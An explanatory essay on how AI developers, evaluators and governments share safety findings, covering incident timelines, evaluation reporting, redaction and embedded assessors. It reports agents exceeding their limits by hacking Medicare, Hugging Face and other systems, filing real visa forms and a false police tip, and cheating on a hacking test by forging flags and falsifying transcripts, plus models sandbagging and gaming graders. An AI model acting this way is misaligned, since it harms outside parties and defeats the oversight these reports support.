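# Sharing safety-relevant information among AI agents, developers and overseers through imperfect channels

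## Who needs to tell whom what

Sharing safety-relevant information means passing facts that bear on the safety of an AI system from those who have them to those who need them. These facts include test results, warnings about flaws, and reports of misuse and accidents. Many first come to light inside the companies that build AI models, but the people who would have to act on them often work elsewhere, such as at a rival company, in a government department, or at an organisation whose website an AI system has just broken into. The channels between them include published reports, legal notifications, log files and messages between AI systems. These channels are all imperfect because messages get lost or arrive late, senders withhold or redact facts, and people or programs occasionally send false messages.

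### The parties and their messages

A developer is a company or group that trains an AI model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A downstream developer is a company that builds a product on somebody else's model. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as a web browser, over many steps and with limited human direction. Messages are often about agents, but agents also send messages to one another and to the people supervising them. Outside evaluators test models but are not part of the company that built them. Governments write rules, receive notifications and can themselves be harmed, as several agencies were in 2026. An overseer is anyone whose job is to check an AI system or its developer, including a company's own safety team, an evaluator or a regulator.

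Developers can use each other's knowledge. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) gives the example of a developer that revises its safety policy after learning of a capability or risk that someone else found. According to the paper, governments also need a detailed understanding of the risks and how to reduce them, with help from independent experts.

The four main kinds of message include evaluation results, warnings of flaws and threat reports. Evaluation results are findings from tests of a model's safety-relevant abilities and tendencies. If a developer's staff attack their own model and discover that it can plan a network intrusion, the developer might brief a government agency before release. Warnings of flaws describe weaknesses that others could exploit. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes a public form through which outsiders can report security vulnerabilities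 to the company. Threat reports describe people who misuse a model or try to. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists seven that OpenAI published between February 2024 and June 2025, the earliest of them on hackers and other actors with ties to states.

An incident report is an account of an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit that people had set for it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts one such event, which Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. Nobody had hacked the model or told it to do this.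 The case seems to fit what the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA call a control incident in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator imposed. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for advanced AI.) The agencies treat the affected parties, the government and the public as separate recipients, so one event can call for three different messages.

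People often confuse three activities that use such messages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025, distinguishes them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is a continuing exchange of findings that may help prevent trouble. It runs in several directions and depends heavily on trust. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law or an order requires it. Incident response is containing the event and recovering from it in real time.

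A government that confuses these can end up receiving reports that nobody is able to act on. The Forum also expects companies to share less if taking part in an exchange exposes them to a duty to report. Its members would bear such duties, which may influence its preference for narrow definitions, but the distinction itself seems sound.

### One finding, five steps

A finding passes through five steps before it is useful. Someone observes it, decides whether to send it, puts it into words and transmits it, and then the receiver decides whether to believe it and act. An Australian case from 2026 shows all five steps unusually well, because a minister later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in parliament. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) arranges the messages into a timeline.

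Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in an internal test hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent was running without the safeguards that public models normally have. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed the breach for weeks. The company's security team had documented it by 12 August, in a retrospective review of what the company said were "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI carried out the review after news broke that its agents had also hacked into Hugging Face, a US technology firm.

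Observation fails when the observer misses an event or misreads it. Later steps rarely repair this, because an event that nobody saw produces no message, and a message about a botched test is still wrong even if it is delivered perfectly.

Once OpenAI knew, it took another four weeks to write to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The failure at the point of deciding whether to tell is withholding, which can be permanent or, as here, temporary. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro reported in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. That reason has some merit. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that if legal deadlines presuppose a finished analysis of causes, companies will submit premature and unreliable reports. But outsiders can't tell whether a company is delaying to check facts or for its own convenience,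 and OpenAI itself came round to favouring earlier disclosure. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", The Straits Times reported.

In its email, OpenAI presented the matter as a "security vulnerability" and described what the model had been able to read on the server. It added that its review had "found no evidence" of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. The strength of such a statement depends on how thorough the search was, so a reader who knows nothing about the search can't judge it.

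The failure to watch for in the wording is omission, which is hard to catch because every sentence can be true while the one fact that matters is missing. A reader tends to notice only after asking a specific question and getting no answer. After Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during testing, members of the US Congress asked whether anyone at the company, or at an outside firm called Irregular, had seen anomalous activity in the test environments before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. Anthropic's first reply did not address the question, so they repeated it in a follow-up letter, which Rep. Casar's office published.

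The next step is transmission, where a message can be lost or delayed. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42am on Thursday 10 September to an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff there first saw it at 2.12pm on Friday, during what the agency calls a daily sweep. The inbox also attracted hoaxes, and the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, conceded that the agency could manage it better, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The receiver is usually a chain of people, and this message still had to travel further inside the government. Information Age reports that word reached the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

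On the Monday, Services Australia's security team began checking whether the vulnerability was real, and on Tuesday 15 September it confirmed that it was. Checking was sensible because anyone can write to a public tip line and claim to be OpenAI. The receiver can make two opposite mistakes, accepting a forged report or disbelieving a true one, and precautions against one tend to make the other more likely.

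That summer, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 also submitted a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a police site that collects information on unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form as if it were a witness, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A spam check stopped the tip before any investigator read it. Police officials did not explain why, so it is unclear whether the check would also have blocked a true tip in similar words. The case also shows that a false message can be sent without any motive to deceive.

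Hoefer distinguishes at least three times in the Philadelphia episode: when the event occurred, when the developer detected it and when the developer gave notice. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), the model submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Detection therefore took 72 days and notification another nine. For the Medicare breach, detection took up to 54 days and notification at least another 29. In both cases the longer delay came before the developer knew about the event, so a stricter notification deadline would not have shortened it.

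### Firm A and Firm B

In the Australian and Philadelphia cases, the receiver could act alone once it believed the message. Services Australia, for example, could patch its server without OpenAI's cooperation. A finding is harder to act on when the right response requires two parties to act together.

Take two imaginary developers. Firm A runs an evaluation and finds that its new model has a dangerous capability, say the ability to break into well-defended computer networks unaided. Firm B has a similar model, built in a similar way, which probably has the capability too. Both firms would rather pause together, while they work on safeguards, than carry on together. But a firm that pauses alone loses business to its rival, and the danger remains in the world anyway through the rival's model. Some made-up numbers fix the idea, with Firm A's payoff first in each cell:

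| | Firm B pauses | Firm B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A pauses** | 2, 2 | −4, 1 |
| **Firm A continues** | 1, −4 | 0, 0 |

If Firm A were sure that B would pause, it would pause too, because its payoff would be 2 instead of 1. If it were sure that B would continue, it would continue, because its payoff would be 0 instead of −4. If A is unsure, let *p* be the probability it gives to B's pausing. Pausing then gives A an average payoff of 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 4, and continuing gives it *p*. Pausing is better only if 6*p* − 4 > *p*, which means *p* must exceed 0.8. The same goes for Firm B, so even if both firms want the joint pause, neither will pause unless it is more than 80% confident that the other will.

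The assumption that B's model shares the problem has some basis in recent events. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an attacker had infiltrated its systems, without naming a culprit. Five days later OpenAI confirmed that the attack had come from its own test, as Straight Arrow News related in *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. Anthropic's own review then turned up its three cases. In their first letter, which the office of Rep. Casar also published, members of Congress asked whether Anthropic had learned of these only by looking after OpenAI's disclosure. One sequence of this kind proves little about how often rival models share a fault. It does suggest that a finding at one company is a good reason for another to check, and in this instance the public news came after the damage, whereas Firm A would be writing to B beforehand. (Nothing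 has happened yet in the example, so Firm A may have no incident to report to anyone. Its message to B is information sharing in the Forum's sense.)

Suppose that Firm A does write. Three quite different situations can follow, and everyday phrases such as "B knows" blur them.

"A has told B" may mean only that a message from Firm A reached an inbox at Firm B. At 2.42am on 10 September, for example, a message had reached Services Australia in Canberra, but nobody there had read it.

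Firm B believes Firm A's message when someone at B with the authority to decide has read and accepted it, perhaps after running the same evaluation on B's own model. The message is useful even if B distrusts A, because it shows B where to look. If B cannot repeat the test, it has to judge whether A is competent and honest, and whether A might want a competitor to stop.

It is not enough for A and B each to believe the finding if both are to act on it. Suppose B has repeated the test and is convinced, but A has had no answer and sees only a 50% chance that B took the warning seriously and will pause. For A, pausing is then worth 6 × 0.5 − 4 = −1 and continuing is worth 0.5, so A continues. B guesses that A is in doubt and continues too. Both models stay in service even though both firms know the fact and would prefer to stop. Common knowledge would solve this, meaning that each firm knows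 the fact, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. A sufficiently high degree of shared confidence may also be enough.

The law can also allow companies to share information while leaving it unclear whether they may act on it together. US antitrust agencies stated in 2014 that properly sharing technical data on cyber threats is unlikely to breach competition law. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, that statement does not necessarily cover agreements about how fast to develop AI or when to release it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that companies would need a narrow government waiver to coordinate on pace, and a lawsuit already accuses four developers of an unlawful agreement to slow down, as the Center for AI Safety notes in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Several current and former antitrust officials doubt that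 genuine safety work needs any exemption. For now, Firm A's lawyers might well approve the email that describes the capability but hold back the one that proposes a date for the pause.

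## What an evaluation report tells its reader

Suppose Firm A's email to Firm B gives its evaluation result only as "our new model completed 7 of 20 network intrusion tasks". Firm B could do very little with that, because its engineers would not know which model Firm A had tested, whether 7 is a lot, or how hard Firm A had tried to get the model to complete more tasks.

### What belongs in the report

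Firm B needs to know which model was tested. Developers keep unreleased models that are more capable than the ones they sell, and they replace both kinds every few months, so the date of a finding can matter a great deal. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. METR published the review on 5 November. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models, going by the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A reader who missed the date could easily have assumed that the verdict covered those too.

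Firm A should also state whether the model's safeguards were on during the test. A model that refuses hacking requests will score badly on a hacking test even if it has the skill. A test with the safeguards on measures roughly what an ordinary customer could do with the model, while a test with them off measures what a thief could do with a stolen copy or what the model could do inside the company. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was running without the safeguards that public models have, so the public version's test results would have been the wrong ones to consult.

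Elicitation means drawing a capability out of a model, for instance by giving it better tools, clearer instructions, more attempts or extra training. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and published reports often include little about it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, cites work showing that evaluations of agents often omit the cost and the harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. Cost matters because a model that fails with $10 of computing time may succeed with $1,000.

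The scoring rule can change a result just as much. A model that completes a task in one attempt out of ten, on average, passes 10% of the time if Firm A allows a single attempt, but 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰) if Firm A allows ten independent attempts and counts any success as a pass.

The reader also needs to know how people do on the same tasks. A score of 7 out of 20 would be worrying if professional hackers given a week managed 8, and much less so if first-year students managed 15 in an afternoon. Twenty tasks is also a small sample. A standard 95% interval around 7 out of 20 runs from about 18% to 57%, and it accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that the tasks were the wrong ones to use.

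STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025 for chemical and biological evaluations, covers most of this. It also asks developers to explain how a test relates to a real threat and how they judged risk from the results. Both additions seem worthwhile, since a report can describe a test in full without explaining why the developer found the result acceptable.

### What developers publish

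Developers put many of their results into system cards, which describe a model's evaluations and safeguards. Two of Anthropic's cards gave figures for how much faster its progress had become. This matters for safety because AI systems that speed up the building of their successors leave people less time to catch problems. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the speed-up was given as at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model (Anthropic's smaller line). The Indian Express reported that METR's November estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

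All three figures could be true at once, even though they look like a rising series. "At least 1.5" is a lower bound, and METR's interval contains 1.7. Part of the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 comes from a change in the models counted, since thezvi notes that the higher figure includes recent internal models. A reader who has only the headline number from each document can't tell whether Anthropic sped up between documents or someone changed what they were counting.

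METR based its speed-up figure of 1.9 on benchmark scores. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR has reason to be wary of such answers. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because of problems with the sample size, question design and framing of a survey on model use. It also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. If a report gives "the speed-up" without naming the measure, its reader can't tell whether theyardstick was benchmark scores, which gave 1.9, or staff estimates, which gave 12.

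A developer can also state its best guess and leave out its doubts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of Anthropic's August risk report, one public and one that METR read in private. The public version reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two was plausible. The public statement fairly reported the company's best guess but omitted the doubt, which readers most need when an estimate is close to a threshold. METR, which had seen both versions, thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

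Companies often define their thresholds loosely. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety framework is the policy in which a company explains how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks, and ideally which test results would make it act. The team recorded a score, supporting quotations and its reasoning for each company on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

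The overall scores call for some caution. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the marks may be low because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. They also scored only whether a commitment was written down, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. The finding about risk tolerance is more reliable, because anyone can check whether a framework states a measurable limit.

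Ding and colleagues similarly examined what the developers of 24 AI research systems had released. They found code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% had the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. These were not safety evaluations, but the pattern may well apply to those too, because a full record of what a model did reveals more than the code that ran it.

### What a negative result is worth

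A negative result means that the evaluator looked for a dangerous capability or behaviour and did not find it. How reassuring this should be depends on how likely the capability or behaviour was before the test, how often the test detects it when it is present, and how often the test gives a false alarm.

Suppose 10% of models like Firm A's have the dangerous capability. The test detects it in 80% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 5% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the capability, and the test detects it in 80 of them and misses it in 20. Of the 900 models without it, 45 set off a false alarm and 855 test negative. So 20 of the 875 models that test negative, or about 2.3%, have the capability.

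In general, if *p* is the prior probability, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the probability that remains after a negative result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose instead that poor elicitation makes the test miss the capability in 30% of the cases where it would otherwise have found it. The detection rate drops from 80% to 56%. The test misses 44 dangerous models instead of 20, and the remaining probability of danger is 44 out of 899, or about 4.9%. The risk has more than doubled, but Firm A might describe both tests in the same words if it left out how it elicited the capability.

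Readers can also start from different priors. If Firm B thinks that 30% of such models are dangerous, the same negative result from the better test lowers its estimate for this model to about 8.3%. Firm A can't settle that disagreement by reporting its test more fully, but it can give Firm B the means to estimate *d* and *f*, so that the two firms can focus their disagreement on the prior.

A positive result is also less conclusive than it sounds. The original numbers give 80 true alarms and 45 false ones, so a model that sets off the alarm has a 64% chance of being dangerous. Firm B would be right to repeat the test before shutting anything down.

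### Models that recognise tests or cheat on them

The 30% failure rate is invented, but it could plausibly arise with a capable model. A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better during the test, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research investigates scheming, in which a model works covertly against its developers' intentions, and has studied the problem with OpenAI since at least 2025. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the results of this joint work. The two organisations stress-tested training meant to prevent scheming, and showed that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behaviour. They also found that, as training by reward continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for.

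Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its makers intend. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that outsiders can learn much from these scores, because it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks. This means nobody outside the company knows *d* in the calculation, and it may be quite low.

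More tests help only if they fail for different reasons. If Firm A runs a second test that is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors, a second negative result cuts the remaining probability that the model is dangerous from 2.3% to about 0.5%. But if the first test missed its 20 dangerous models because they recognised it as a test, another test of the same style will miss them again, and the probability will barely change, to about 2.4%. A system card that lists many negative results can be much weaker evidence than it appears if the tests share a weakness.

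Cheating on a capability test usually has the opposite effect, because the model gets credit for something it has not done. Gray Swan, a startup that tests models independently, measured how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch story, gives rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. With rates this far apart, a reader can't adjust every model's score for cheating by the same amount. The low rates may also be understated, because a model that recognised the scenarios as tests might have cheated less than it does elsewhere.

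If cheating raises the false alarm rate in the example from 5% to 20%, the chance that a model with a positive result is dangerous falls from 64% to 31%. The chance that a model with a negative result is dangerous rises only slightly, from 2.3% to 2.7%. On a test of good behaviour, however, a model that games the scoring looks safer than it is, which makes negative results less reliable.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an agent proves success by capturing a secret string, or "flag". Many faced tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any of their tasks. An evaluator who checked only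 the flags would have recorded passes on impossible tasks. Checking the transcripts would have helped, but agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of those the investigators evaluated.

### Letting outsiders in

Most readers can't repeat a developer's tests, but an outside evaluator with access to the company can examine them on the readers' behalf. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the company's reason for inviting outside evaluators. It argues that Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. The public would then hear from evaluators as well as the developer, and the usefulness of the evaluators'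 reports would depend on what they may see and publish.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for evaluators to be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them. But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the negotiations that followed, reported that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were worried that evaluators' staff would carry secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to one person.

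Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said that it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. However, existing contracts already put the companies in a strong position. One that Reuters saw can prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

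The evaluators had set out their own conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The conditions were independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms with METR. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes a scheme with three tiers:

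| Tier | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrowly scoped investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Their findings without approval, though Anthropic may redact and they may publicly challenge the redactions |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as in the second tier |

METR has third-tier access, so it can publish a finding that Anthropic dislikes, and can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the content. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has first-tier access and needs permission to publish. A lack of criticism in SecureBio's report would therefore be weaker evidence that it had none than a lack of criticism in METR's.

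A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo would spend four months investigating whether models undermine attempts to align or control them. METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire would analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. The post also includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

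Transluce had the shortest job. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The review could give outsiders some idea of the detection rate they need for the calculation. But Transluce cannot share results about internal-only models with the public, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

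Apollo's terms show most clearly what can happen to a finding before it reaches the reader. As thezvi quotes them, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The terms are stricter about what Apollo learns from conversations with employees, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined and describe how this limits the conclusions, so readers could at least know that information is missing and roughly where.

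### Secrets and independence

The companies' worry about leaks is reasonable. An evaluator with broad access learns things that would be valuable to a competitor, and the best evaluators tend to work for several labs. METR, for example, worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Evaluators can also be attacked. METR's *Updates* page lists two security incidents from that year. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, and in the other they systematically probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a company should still consider the risk of theft when deciding what to put on an evaluator's laptop.

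A company's trade secrets are often also evidence of risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, if a new training method makes a model better at hiding its intentions, the method is both a trade secret and the first thing a safety evaluator would want to describe. A rule that protects trade secrets without exception would therefore also protect the company from criticism, even if nobody intended that.

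Critics also worry about the power developers have over evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know something is expected in return for their privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. There is some direct evidence for this concern. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit whose chief scientist took part in the Hugging Face investigation, acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their findings and took no payment from OpenAI for the work. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but an evaluator still needs developers to give it access for its next report.

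OpenAI's November arrangements attracted sharper criticism, because Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her as saying that such conversations "help you find your blind spots." Under Apollo's terms, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and is not on a pre-approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not leave the company with the final word on so much of it. (The magazine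 discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) thezvi welcomed the pilots and thought the assessors were well chosen, but observed that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models that matter most for checking its key safety claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives the company's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task, which includes model checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems.

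Both descriptions can be accurate. This kind of access suits an assessor who wants to test a specific claim about a model. It is much less suited to discovering problems that nobody at the company has mentioned, which an assessor might learn about through casual conversations and internal messages. The pilots may produce good evidence on the questions they were set up to answer, but readers should not treat them as a general inspection of OpenAI.

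Even METR's broader access at Anthropic has limits. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said the comparison worked against the company, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, whereas six people reading an employee's volume of documents will leave some of it unread. In the Hugging Face investigation, too, there was so much material that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

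### What redaction does to a report

The report on Hugging Face opens with a redaction statement, in which the investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing further that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but it agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. When OpenAI redacted something, the two sides looked for wording that would tell readers what kind of thing was missing. The opening statement indicates whether OpenAI removed anything important that they could not agree how to describe.

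This helps the reader, who would otherwise have to wonder about every page. But the statement covers only what the investigators had seen and judged important, so it excludes any transcripts they never received. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps in the data. The statement also does not cover changes of emphasis and tone, some of which the investigators made in response to OpenAI's feedback and disclosed separately.

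Some redactions matter much more than others. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. METR (2026) also worked from an unredacted text when it reviewed the report for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had a version with five passages that the public could not read. In all these cases, METR commented on an argument that Anthropic had written and largely published, so other people could follow most of the reasoning.

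In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were quite uncertain what to make of it. A competent reviewer's verdict is a decent substitute for hidden evidence that points clearly one way. Redaction does the most damage when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was here, because another competent reviewer might have reached a different verdict and the public cannot find out.

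Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. But he argued that an account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might also give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that METR is worried about. This is a serious argument, and it would justify a good deal of secrecy about training methods, but it is a weaker reason to withhold evidence of how large the speed-up is, unless that evidence reveals the methods.

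Cotra had made the opposing case in September, before METR published the assessment. She argued that scientists have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. In her view, the field can't develop safety standards if it relies on opaque judgement. An auditor's signature works in accounting because everyone broadly agrees on how to add up the books, but AI evaluators are still working out their methods and need other people to see the evidence and find the mistakes.

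Suppose that, in the negative-result example, Firm A redacts its account of elicitation and Firm B thinks good and poor elicitation equally likely. The average detection rate is then 68%, so after the negative result Firm B would estimate a 3.6% chance that the model is dangerous. If it had seen the redacted paragraph, its estimate would have been 2.3% for good elicitation or 4.9% for poor elicitation. If Firm B would accept a risk of no more than 3%, its decision depends on the quality of the elicitation, which the redaction hides.

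METR's current terms for its embedded work at Anthropic may lead to fuller reports. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, but under the October agreement it can require only narrowly defined redactions. McCandlish described the assessment as separate from the embedded work, which began much later. The new limits on redaction have not yet been tested by a finding that Anthropic would strongly prefer to keep private.

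## Why a party may withhold or shade what it knows

Suppose a model's safety is scored from 0 (most dangerous) to 100 (safest), and every score is equally likely before testing. Firm A has tested its model and knows the score. A regulator doesn't know the score, and the lower it believes the score is, the more tightly it will restrict the model. Firm A wants the regulator to believe the score is higher than it is, and the regulator knows this. How much Firm A can convey depends largely on whether the regulator can check what Firm A tells it.

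### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the receiver cannot verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows a number and a receiver who hears a message about it and then takes an action that affects them both. Say the regulator wants restrictions that fit the true score, while Firm A wants the regulator to act as if the score were 10 points higher. (Firm A does not want to escape all restrictions, because an accident would hurt it too.)

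If the regulator believed exact figures, Firm A would report a score of 50 as 60. The regulator would expect this and subtract 10, so Firm A would report 70, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from exact figures.

The regulator can believe a vaguer report. Suppose Firm A says only whether its score is above or below 30. The regulator then acts on the middle of the reported range, which is 15 for a low report and 65 for a high one. If the true score is 30, Firm A would like the regulator to act on 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it does not care which report it makes. With a lower score it prefers 15, and with a higher score it prefers 65. Firm A therefore has no reason to lie.

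Crawford and Sobel showed that, under standard assumptions, in every equilibrium the sender divides the range of possible values into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the truth. An equilibrium is a situation in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) identified incorrect statements in the original proof and repaired it, and the theorem still holds.

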